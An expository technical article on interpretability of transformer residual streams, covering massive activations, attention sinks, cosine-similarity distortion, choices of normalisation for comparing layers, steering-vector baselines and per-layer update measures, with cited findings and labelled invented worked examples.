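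*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear at layer 7. The learned gain before that layer's MLP lengthens the first token's vector far more than other tokens' vectors, because the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large gains. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the MLP's input, fixed for each model, determines whether a token develops massive activations. The two accounts are compatible if this coordinate makes up a large part of s.

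The next normalisation layer scales the token's vector back to standard length, which shrinks its ordinary values to almost zero. In Llama 2 7B, the layer divides a vector of norm 3,044 by about 48, so the value 2,622 becomes 55 and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same vector from every token with massive activations. Attention heads use this predictable vector. A head's attention weights must sum to one, and a head with nothing useful to attend to can place most of its weight on such a token, which researchers call an attention sink.

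### Origins in training and models without them

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models through training and found no massive activations at the start. By the end, the largest value was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion model and 3,200 times in the 12-billion model. The smallest model fails both parts of the 2024 definition but shows the same pattern, so fixed thresholds are unsuitable for small models. The ratio can also be misleading. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out that it can rise while the largest value is falling, which happens when the median falls faster.

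Which coordinates hold the largest values depends on the random seed. In *The Life Cycle*, three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their seed had no top-three coordinate in common, so a list of coordinates from one model cannot be relied on for another, even with the same architecture. In one of the three models, the final top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The paper also found that weight decay limits the size of these values, with the peak roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay setting. In an experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest value in a 7-billion-parameter model was likewise smaller with ordinary weight decay (3,818) than without it (12,275).

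It is less clear why training produces massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that, together with attention sinks, they keep self-attention from mixing tokens too much. Fahradyan, Ali and Calvo-Ordoñez (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, also found them in image classifiers that are not transformers. They report that as language models train, the rise of massive activations closely tracks resistance to small disturbances of the token embeddings. This correlation may not be causal, since other things also change during training.

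Models can do without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model with different designs. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 when they also normalised each block's output, to 153 when they replaced normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate, and to 186 when they gave each attention head a gate controlled by the current stream. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.1 in the original model and between 9.8 and 10.1 in these three. Attention sinks became rare in the gated model but remained common in the other two, so they do not depend on massive activations.

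Released models show a less consistent pattern. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. Gemma 2 normalises its block outputs as OLMo 2 does, but it has massive activations whenever the text opens with the model's beginning-of-sequence marker, and none otherwise. A large gain in Gemma 2's output normalisation may be one reason they still occur. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the same kind of outlier formed there too.

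Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, propose replacing the residual sum with a weighted average of the stream and the block's output. They argue that the resulting limit on the norm mitigates massive activations. But the limit is the size of the largest block output, and massive activations typically come from one or two very large block outputs, so the limit alone does not prevent them.

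### Coordinates that inflate cosine similarity

Some coordinates are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them carried massive activations. Leaving out the first position does not remove these coordinates. They matter most for cosine similarity, which people often use because they believe it removes problems of scale.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of two vectors but still reflects any component they share. Suppose every stream consists of a shared offset of norm 40 and a token-specific part of norm 30, with all these parts at right angles. Any two tokens then have a cosine of 1,600/2,500, or 0.64. If the offset is 120 and the specific part 50 at a later layer, the cosine is 0.85. The average cosine therefore rises with depth, as if tokens were becoming more alike, though their specific parts are still at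 right angles. Subtracting the average vector at each layer removes the offset and brings both cosines down to about zero.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that very few coordinates can cause this. For 500,000 random pairs of tokens in each of four early transformers, they split the cosine into the contributions of its coordinates. At layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent of it. In the model's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens with a value of exactly 180 in that coordinate would have a cosine of about 0.99 even if their other 767 coordinates were unrelated.

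Subtracting the average is enough when the large coordinate is nearly constant across tokens. If it varies strongly, it still determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel found this in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates drove the variation in cosine even after subtracting the average. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens, fixes this by giving every coordinate the same variance. It made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity at nearly every layer. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly because of a handful of coordinates, did about as well as the middle ones.

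Findings differ on how much subtracting the average achieves by itself. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports that earlier work by Biś and colleagues traced high cosines to a drift that all tokens share, and found that removing the average made the directions almost uniform. Timkey and van Schijndel's results for GPT-2 and XLNet are a good reason not to rely on this in late layers. Some studies apply several corrections at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of document embeddings, the median cosine fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after three steps: subtracting the average, removing the direction of greatest variance and standardising. The paper calls the second step decisive because that direction encodes the average, but the first step had already removed the average.

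Standardising can itself go wrong if the sample includes massive activations. If 99 tokens vary by about 0.3 around zero in some coordinate and the first token has the value 2,600, the standard deviation is about 259. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation from 0.3 to about 0.001, which effectively deletes the coordinate for the other 99 tokens. It is best to set aside the tokens with massive activations before computing the averages and standard deviations.

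### Reporting a layer without the distortion

A good first step is to report the first position separately and state whether the text opens with a beginning-of-sequence marker. Dividing every other token's norm by the layer's median then shows whether any similar tokens remain. Llama 2 7B usually has a second such token at a full stop or line break, and Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Falcon-7B and some Gemma 3 models at words such as "polished" and "cold". In *The Life Cycle*, even the position of the main attention sink varied between random seeds.

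The median and a few quantiles are a good summary of the norms of the remaining tokens. The median stays close to the ordinary norm as long as clearly fewer than half of the positions have massive activations, but high quantiles are less robust. In a ten-token prompt where two tokens have massive activations, those two largely determine the 90th percentile, so short prompts are a poor basis for a norm profile.

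It also helps to list the largest coordinates at each layer, with their values and their shares of the squared norm. Shi and colleagues summarize the shares by summing their squares over all coordinates. The sum is 1 if a single coordinate accounts for the entire squared norm and 1/d if all d coordinates are equally large in magnitude. For a vector of 4,096 coordinates whose only nonzero values are 2,622 and 1,547, it is 0.62, compared with a minimum of 0.0002. However, a massive activation need not dominate its token's norm. In the 51-million-parameter model in *The Life Cycle*, deleting the largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5 per cent.

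A final check is to repeat the analysis without these tokens and coordinates, dropping the same coordinates at every layer. Any difference between layers that remains does not depend on them. But normalising the reduced vector doesn't reproduce the next block's input, because the model includes the large values when it computes the scale factor. For the first token of Llama 2 7B, dropping the two coordinates before normalising would make the others roughly 150 times larger than they were in the block's input.

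Removing the values from the running model is much riskier. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, and perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing four typical values did no harm, and neither did replacing the massive ones with their averages, so this model relies on them as constants and not as information about the text. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models and found that the effect varied widely. Zeroing raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in their run of Llama 2 7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B, and they found no reliable way to predict which models would break. In an untested model, replacing the values with their averages is safer than zeroing them.

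## Choosing a normalisation for the question asked

Suppose a researcher records the residual stream on passages about the sea and on similar passages about other things, then averages each group. The difference between the two averages is a vector called the mean difference, and its length is a common measure of how strongly a layer represents the concept. The table gives invented figures for two layers of a pre-norm model. The spread is the standard deviation, within each group, of the streams' projections onto the direction of the mean difference.

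| | Layer 6 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the mean difference | 6 | 15 |
| Typical norm of the stream | 60 | 300 |
| Spread along the mean difference | 3 | 5 |
| Difference as a share of the norm | 10% | 5% |
| Difference in units of spread | 2 | 3 |

The difference is larger at layer 20 in raw size and in units of spread, but larger at layer 6 as a share of the norm. Each of these rankings is correct for a different question.

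Raw size describes the running sum. The final normalisation layer divides the whole final stream by a single scale factor, so if no later block changed them, a difference of 15 would reach the output matrix 2.5 times as large as a difference of 6. Raw sizes also set a minimum on how much the writes between two layers differ between the groups. If the difference grows from 6 to 15, those writes must differ by a vector of length at least 9.

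The share of the norm describes the concept's relative size in the next block's input. That block's normalisation layer divides the whole stream, including the concept, by the same scale factor, and the rest of the stream is much larger at layer 20. The ratio to the spread describes how reliably a passage's group can be identified from its projection alone.

### Dividing by a norm

The simplest normalisation divides each token's vector by its own norm:

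ĥ = h / ‖h‖

Dividing each activation vector by its own norm gives every vector length 1 at every layer, so the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If all tokens at a layer have the typical norm for that layer, the mean difference becomes 0.10 at layer 6 and 0.05 at layer 20.

This division also discards differences in norm between tokens. Suppose the streams at layer 6 all point the same way, with norm 63 in passages about the sea and 57 in the others. The mean difference is 6 before the division and zero after it, because both groups then have the same vector. The next block does not receive the difference either, so discarding it does not matter if the question is about that block. The difference in norm can still affect later blocks, because adding the same vector to a shorter stream changes its direction more.

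Dividing by one constant per layer keeps such differences. If s is the typical norm at the layer, for example the median, then

h̃ = h / s

or, to give a typical stream the length that a normalisation layer produces before its gain,

h̃ = √d · h / s

The first version again gives 0.10 and 0.05. The second gives 6.4 and 3.2 with 4,096 coordinates. The norms of 63 and 57 become 1.05 and 0.95, and every angle and ratio within the layer stays the same. Only the growth of the norm between layers is removed, and it can be restored if the constants were kept.

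Dividing each token's vector by its own norm is the better choice when a few very long vectors would otherwise dominate an average. Gahtan and colleagues averaged each text's vectors over positions before measuring how similar a model's layers are. Of their sixteen models, only Gemma-3-12b showed no excess similarity between layers. Its first position has about 11 times the usual norm at layer 7. When they divided each token's vector by its norm before averaging, Gemma-3-12b showed excess similarity like the other fifteen. Dividing the whole layer by one constant could not have done this, because it would have left the ratio of 11 to 1 unchanged.

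Vectors with very large norms can also distort the normalising constant, unless it is the median. If one of 100 positions at layer 20 has norm 20,000, the concept accounts for 5 per cent of the median norm, 3 per cent of the mean norm and 0.7 per cent of the root mean square norm.

The root mean square is a common choice because it gives every layer the same total squared size, which suits methods that minimise squared error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracted the mean and divided by the root mean square norm before training a single network on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They found that massive activations concentrate 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of their models along one direction, with 96.4 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. If the deviations from the mean in that model have a root mean square length of 1, their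 components in all other directions have a combined root mean square length of only 0.19.

That direction accounts for much less of the variance at the model's final layer, so the same procedure would leave ordinary variation larger there than in the middle layers. Leaving out the first position reduced the direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 per cent.

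### What the next block receives

A researcher who wants to know what a block receives can apply that block's own normalisation layer. For RMSNorm, with ε set to zero, this is

N(h) = g ⊙ (√d · h / ‖h‖)

Without the gain g, the result is that of per-token division multiplied by √d, so the differences in the example are 6.4 at layer 6 and 3.2 at layer 20. The gain can reverse this ranking. If the coordinates that carry the concept have gains of about 0.5 at layer 6 and 1.5 at layer 20, the differences become about 3.2 and 4.8.

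When comparing layers, it is usually better to leave the gain out, because the weights that follow can absorb it and its size alone is not very informative. To find out how strongly a block responds to the concept, one can multiply the vector by the gain and the weights that follow to get the inputs to the block's neurons or attention heads. The gain is also necessary when the researcher plans to pass the vector to a particular block. The attention and MLP blocks of the same layer have separate normalisation layers with different gains, so researchers should state which one they used.

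A method that fits a separate linear map at each layer is less sensitive to the choice of normalisation. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes that place the words of a sentence so that the distances between them match those in its grammatical tree. The probe's matrix can absorb LayerNorm's centring and gain, and the bias cancels because the probe uses only differences between words. Only the division by each token's own scale factor remains, because no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

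In GPT-2, even this division made little difference. The best probe recovered 77.6 per cent of the links in the trees from raw streams and 77.4 per cent from normalised ones. Averaged over all the measured depths, normalising lowered the score by half a percentage point, and the gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest, where the norm grows sharply. This result depends on fitting a new probe each time, because the fitted matrix can absorb a change of scale. A directly measured mean difference has no such matrix, so it changes with the scale.

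This option does not suit post-norm models or OLMo 2, whose blocks take the stream without normalising it.

### Equalising coordinates and directions

Standardising treats each coordinate separately. If coordinate i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over the tokens at a layer, then

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Besides curbing outlier coordinates, this discards the original differences in variance, and it takes no account of correlations between coordinates.

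Correlations between coordinates make the standardised length of a mean difference hard to interpret. Suppose the difference of 6 at layer 6 lies equally in two coordinates. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 each, the standardised difference has length 2. If their correlation is 0.8, a standard deviation of 2.24 each gives the same spread of 3 along the difference, but the standardised length is 2.7. Standardising is more useful for comparing tokens with one another.

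Timkey and van Schijndel also tried replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector, which requires no averages from other text. Ranking improved agreement with human judgements of word similarity at every layer, though often less than standardising did. It discards the sizes of the coordinates, and an outlier coordinate still takes the top or bottom rank in almost every vector.

Whitening takes correlations into account. With the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix C of the streams at a layer, it computes

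z = C^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Whitening gives activations a variance of 1 in every direction and removes the correlations between their dimensions. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes it as a standard first step in classical sparse coding, where it prevents learning from favouring high-variance directions.

After whitening, the mean difference Δ has length √(Δᵀ C⁻¹ Δ), where C is the covariance within the groups. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this length is at least the ratio of the difference to its spread, so in the example it is at least 2 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 20. It can be much larger. Suppose that at layer 6 the projection on the mean difference has a correlation of 0.9 with the projection on a second direction, whose average is the same in both groups. A linear classifier can use the second projection to cancel most of the noise in the first, which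 reduces the spread from 3 to 1.3 and raises the whitened length to 4.6. If layer 20 has no such direction, layer 6 now ranks first. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) makes the same distinction between the spread of a projection and the smaller spread that remains when the other directions are held fixed.

The drawback is that whitening divides by the standard deviation in every direction, even where it is tiny. If the streams have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along some direction, whitening multiplies everything there by 100, including rounding errors. It also magnifies errors in the estimated covariance matrix. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 tokens, at least 3,097 directions show no variance, so the matrix has no inverse. Even with 16,384 independent tokens, if every direction truly had variance 1, the estimates would range from about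 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening would then double the lengths in some directions and shrink them by a third in others. Setting a minimum variance limits the magnification, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen.

Low variance is not a reliable sign of noise. Guda found in eighteen models that the output vector of the predicted token is nearly orthogonal to the directions in which the residual stream varies most, and that interventions on low-variance directions affected the generated text. This is a good reason not to ignore those directions, but whitening gives the useful and useless ones the same weight.

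### Separation along one direction

When the question concerns a single direction, the covariance matrix is unnecessary. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses the discriminability index

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where the means and standard deviations are those of the two groups' projections on the direction. In the example, d′ is 2 at layer 6 and 3 at layer 20. If the projections follow normal distributions with equal spread and the groups are equally large, the best cut-off point classifies 84 per cent of cases correctly at layer 6 and 93 per cent at layer 20.

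The d′ index doesn't measure the absolute size of a difference. At layer 6, a difference of 0.02 with a spread of 0.002 has a d′ of 10 but is only about 0.03% of the stream's norm. The concept would be easy to detect there, but that is weak evidence that the next block uses it.

Some evidence suggests that separation matters for behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change what a model does, on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Behaviours with better separation along the steering direction were more reliably steerable. In the 2025 paper, the nine least steerable sets overlapped along this direction and had a larger variance than the most steerable ones, so the spread mattered as well as the gap between the means. These comparisons are between behaviours in one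 model, so they do not establish that the layer with the highest d′ is the best place to steer.

Measuring d′ on the same texts used to find the direction inflates it, so the two steps should use different texts. If two groups of 100 texts were drawn from the same distribution, and the 4,096 coordinates varied independently and equally, d′ along the difference between the groups' sample means would still be about 9. Real streams vary mainly in far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that for individual neurons selected because they respond to a concept, d′ fell from about 6 to about 2 on new texts.

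### Effect on the output

The remaining approach is to measure how much a change in the stream alters the model's predictions. Let v be the change, p and p′ the model's probabilities for the next token before and after it, and s some score of interest, such as one token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). Three common measures are

logit change: s(h + v) − s(h)

KL divergence: Σ p log(p / p′), summed over all tokens

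local gradient: v · ∇s, which approximates the change in s when v is small

These measures can be compared between layers because they all describe the effect on the same output, wherever the change was made. They can't be calculated from the example's table, so the researcher has to run or differentiate the model.

For a small change v, the KL divergence is approximately ½ vᵀFv, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. If F is a hundred times larger in one direction than in another, a vector a tenth as long has the same effect on the predictions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) notes that two changes of the same size can therefore produce very different KL divergences. It adds that the approximation can fail along directions to which training has made the model robust.

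Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore compare steering vectors at equal KL divergence instead of equal norm. They adjust the strength of each vector until the divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. With the divergence fixed at κ, the effect on a behaviour score is approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

in which the length of v cancels. The match holds only for the chosen prompts, model settings and number of generated tokens.

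Gradients also depend on scale, because each normalisation layer divides the gradients passing back through it by its scale factor. The stream is five times as long at layer 20 as at layer 6, so a change of length 1 at layer 20 alters the next block's input only a fifth as much. Comparing gradients alone would make later layers look less important because their streams are longer. Multiplying the gradient by the actual difference corrects this. If the next blocks were otherwise equally sensitive, differences of length 6 at layer 6 and 15 at layer 20 would have effects in the ratio of 6 to 15/5, or 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of their shares of the norm.

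The change also reaches the output directly, because it stays in the stream until the final normalisation layer. That layer's scale factor is the same wherever the change began, so the ratio along this path is 6 to 15. A real gradient combines both paths with the later blocks' responses to the change, and it can match either ranking.

The result also depends on the metric. Raising one token's logit by 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.12 if the token's probability was 50 per cent, but only 0.0007 if it was 0.1 per cent. Prompts matter for the same reason. A change related to the sea may alter the prediction considerably after "the ship sailed across the" and hardly at all after "two plus two equals". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a measure that lies between the two metrics. They weight each logit's change by the token's original probability:

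E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit. For small changes, half of E approximates the KL divergence. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it rightly doesn't change E either. In a test of identifying attention heads that act as backups for others, this measure scored 0.941, compared with 0.905 for unweighted squared logit changes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

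The result also depends on whether we measure the distance between final activations or the change in predictions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually replaced activations with others and found that the predictions were more robust than the final layer's activations. The KL divergence rose sharply only after more than 40 per cent of the original activation had been replaced.

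Large activations need not have large effects. Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing individual coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. Wu and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons by ranking them on gradient times activation and switching off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons harmed English more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by activation size instead, each result held in seven of the nine models tested.

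Removing a component can also have little effect on the output even when the component matters. Gong and colleagues report that removing three heads that help GPT-2 small choose the right name lowers its margin for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads compensate.

### Matching the normalisation to the question

| Question | Suitable normalisation | Layer with the larger value in the example |
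|---|---|---|
| How large is the concept in the running sum that goes to the output? | None; use raw size | 20 (15 against 6) |
| How large is it in the next block's input? | That block's normalisation layer, usually without the gain | 6 (10% against 5%) |
| How large is it compared with a typical stream, keeping differences between tokens? | One constant per layer, preferably the median norm | 6 (10% against 5%) |
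| Which tokens point in similar directions? | Subtract the layer average, then divide each token by its norm; standardise first if a few coordinates dominate | Does not apply |
| How well does this one direction separate the groups? | Divide by the spread, measured on new texts | 20 (3 against 2) |
| How well could any linear classifier separate them? | Whitening with the within-group covariance | Either, depending on correlations |
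| How much does it change the predictions? | Logit change, KL divergence, or gradient times the difference, on stated prompts | Requires running the model |

### Rescaling one layer

You can quickly check any comparison between layers by multiplying all the recorded vectors from one layer by a constant and repeating the analysis. In the example, dividing everything at layer 20 by five gives a mean difference of 3, a norm of 60 and a spread of 1. Layer 6 now has the larger mean difference, 6 compared with 3, but layer 20's share of the norm is still 5 per cent and its separation is still 3.

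Dividing a pre-norm model's residual stream by five just before layer 20, and making every later write five times shorter, would leave its outputs unchanged (ignoring ε), because each later normalisation layer would cancel the factor. A conclusion that changes under this rescaling therefore depends on the scale of the stream. That is legitimate for a question about the running sum, because the real model contains no such division and all its writes go into the same total. For other questions, it usually indicates a mistake.

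The mistake is often hidden in a later step of the analysis, such as using the same threshold at every layer to decide whether a feature is active, or finding the main directions of variance in vectors pooled from several layers. If vectors at layer 20 are five times as long as those at layer 6 and vary in proportion, they contribute 25 times as much variance, so the directions found will mostly reflect layer 20.

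Share of the norm and separation both pass the check but rank the layers differently, so passing does not show which normalisation is right. When Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using raw vectors, a concept's effect on the output seemed to grow with model size. But the added vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the stream's, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when they expressed the vector's strength as a share of the norm, and also when they changed the output measure or chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts. They caution that equal shares of the norm do not guarantee equally strong interventions.

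### Comparing with random directions

The second check is to repeat an intervention with random vectors of the same length. Suppose adding the mean difference raises a logit by 0.8 at layer 6 and by 1.0 at layer 20, while random vectors of matching length typically change it by 0.1 at layer 6 (length 6) and by 0.5 at layer 20 (length 15). The effect is eight times the random one at layer 6 but only twice the random one at layer 20, so the larger effect at layer 20 may be due more to the vector's length than to its direction.

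*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) applies this control to 72 altered prompts on which a model failed. A correction that moved the stream halfway towards its value for the unaltered prompt raised the margin for the correct answer by 2.153 on average. Adding random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.013, and adding random vectors at right angles to the correction lowered it by 0.005. The direction of the correction clearly mattered, but each correction came from that prompt's own unaltered version, so the result is not evidence for a single direction that works on every prompt.

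Purely random directions are a weak baseline. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost orthogonal to the vector being tested, and they point mostly where real activations hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore considers random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, as well as real activations from other texts.

The choice of baseline can make a large difference. In Qwen3-14B, Luo and colleagues compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with 320 random directions of each of three kinds, all matched by KL divergence. The vector changed the behaviour score by 4.23. The 95th percentile of the change was 2.35 for purely random directions, 3.84 for random directions within the eight main directions of variance, and 4.12 for vectors built from the same pairs of examples as the original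 but with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random.

Reversed-pair vectors may be too strict a baseline. Only four of the 320 exceeded the original vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were largely the same vector. Reporting the cosines between the random vectors and the original shows when this happens.

If the comparison involves no intervention, one can instead estimate the noise by splitting the texts into two random groups and measuring the difference between their means. Suppose individual streams typically lie a distance of 50 from the layer average at layer 6 and 250 at layer 20. With 2,000 independent tokens per group, a random split would produce a mean difference of about 1.6 at layer 6 and 7.9 at layer 20. Since the squares of signal and noise add on average, the measured differences of 6 and 15 correspond to true differences of about 5.8 and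 12.7. With fewer tokens, noise could account for most of the measured difference at layer 20 while hardly affecting the one at layer 6.

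## Comparing how much each layer changes the residual stream

A write of norm 20 is large if the stream it joins has norm 40 and small if that stream has norm 400, so comparing blocks at different depths means measuring each write against its own stream. The update ratio r (the write's norm as a share of the stream's) and the cosine c between the write and the stream have already served to explain norm growth. Together they also determine a third common measure, the angle θ between the stream before the block and the stream after it:

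tan θ = r√(1 − c²) / (1 + rc)

provided that 1 + rc is positive. Multiplying both the stream and the write by a constant changes none of the three, so they all pass the rescaling check. The table shows what a write of norm 20 does to a stream of norm 100, depending on where the write points.

| Cosine between write and stream | Norm after the write | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 111.4 | 8.9° |
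| 0 | 102.0 | 11.3° |
| −0.5 | 91.7 | 10.9° |
| −1 | 80 | 0° |

The update ratio is 0.2 in every row. In a pre-norm model, the next block receives only the direction of the stream, so the writes in the first and last rows don't immediately affect that block. They do change how far later writes can turn the stream.

### How the three measures mislead

Large writes within a layer can cancel. Suppose an attention block writes a vector of norm 30 at right angles to a stream of norm 100, and the MLP block then writes a vector of norm 28 in the direction opposite to the attention write. The update ratios are 0.30 and 0.27. The first write turns the stream by 16.7 degrees and the second turns it back by 15.6, so the layer as a whole turns it by 1.1 degrees, although the two blocks' angles add up to about 32 degrees. The attention write may still have mattered, because the MLP block received it,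 but later layers receive almost nothing of either write. The measures are therefore worth computing for each block and also for the whole layer.

A late block can also cancel an update from near the start of the model. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP block writes the massive activations and a block near the end removes them. At the affected tokens, the late block has an update ratio near 1 and a cosine near −1. These values don't reflect its effect on ordinary tokens, which can be summarized with medians over those tokens alone.

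The angle also depends on any component that all tokens share. In the earlier example, the stream has a shared offset of norm 40 and a token-specific part of norm 30. If a layer turns the token-specific part by 90 degrees and leaves the offset alone, the whole stream turns by 50 degrees. With an offset of 120 and a token-specific part of 50, the same change turns the stream by only 32 degrees. Subtracting the layer average first gives 90 degrees in both cases. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that cosines between neighbouring layers' streams in Llama 3.1 70B were often close to 1. The paper attributes this to such shared directions and describes the cosine between the write and the stream as more informative.

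### How long an early write lasts

A write stays in the residual stream, but its share shrinks as the stream grows. Suppose the first MLP block writes a vector of norm 5 to a stream of norm 100, and the stream's norm then grows by 5 per cent per layer. After 30 layers the stream has norm 432, and the write's share has fallen from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If blocks responded to writes in proportion to their share, removing the oldest writes from a layer's input would eventually have little effect. The effective layer horizon is the smallest k for which removing all writes made more than k layers earlier from every layer's input does not noticeably change the model's output.

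In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, each layer's input contained only what a fixed number of preceding layers (the horizon) had written to the residual stream. With the shortest horizons, the loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell smoothly as the horizon lengthened, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have a horizon.

So the horizon in GPT-2 Xl is long, as we could have predicted from the norm profile. At 4.5 per cent growth per layer, the stream ten layers back has 64 per cent of the current stream's norm, and the stream 25 layers back has 33 per cent. The writes from earlier layers add up to a large vector, even though each is a small share of it.

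The loss curve probably overstates how sharply importance declines with distance. A horizon of 25 layers leaves the first 25 of the 48 layers untouched, so part of the recovery comes from truncating fewer layers. Applying horizons of up to 20 only from layer 20 onwards would fix this, but would leave the earlier layers untested. Truncation also reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the next normalisation layer then scales up what remains. A layer can therefore receive an unusual input even if the missing writes contained nothing the layer would have used.

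### Why a small share can still matter

With 4,096 coordinates, the write in the example has a length of about 3.2 in the next block's normalised input and 0.74 in the input 30 layers later. A neuron in the later layer can compensate with weights 4.3 times as large along the write's direction. Those weights also magnify everything else along that direction, so whether the neuron can detect the write depends on how much the other writes vary there. A write of 0.74 is easy to detect if they vary by 0.1, but hard to detect if they vary by 1, as they would if the normalised stream spread evenly over all directions. An early write can therefore remain readable to the end of the model, provided that later blocks write little along its direction.

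To find such connections, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's write from the input of a later layer, while holding the outputs of the layers in between fixed, and measured how much the later layer's write changed. The strongest connections were not always between nearby layers. In Qwen3 32B, a single layer combines features from many earlier ones, which measuring norms would not have revealed.

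### Whether late layers do less

Some of the decline in the update ratio comes from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that after L independent writes of length 1, the next write needs a norm of about √L to overwrite the stream. If writes stay at length 1, the update ratio falls as 1/√L, dropping from 1 to 0.5 over the first four writes but only from 0.16 to 0.11 between the fortieth and the eightieth.

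The pattern in Llama 3.1 70B is different. Csordás and colleagues ran the model on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found that the update ratio was roughly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Steady accumulation would not produce a sudden drop, so the trained layers themselves must change at that depth.

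The cosine changes at the same depth, from negative for much of the first half to positive from the middle onwards. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a move from erasing features to strengthening existing ones, but they warn that a write can do either while also adding a new feature at right angles to the stream, which would not show up in the cosine.

They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded the largest relative change in each later layer's write. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later writes little, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers of this model therefore seem to refine the current prediction, each fairly independently, and their low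 update ratio does not mean they are unimportant.

How far this generalises is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show a similar drop, but in the Qwen3 models the contributions are steadier across depth. Qwen3 32B appears to use all its layers, with the early ones mattering less than the late ones. Taking the largest change over positions and prompts detects rare uses of a layer, but it also lets one unusual token strongly influence the result.

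In a regression on 132 open models that controlled for width, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher. However, harder problems did not shift computation towards later layers, and each layer of Qwen2.5 14B was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They conclude that larger models mostly spread similar computations over more layers, though the layer-prediction result comes from a single pair of models.

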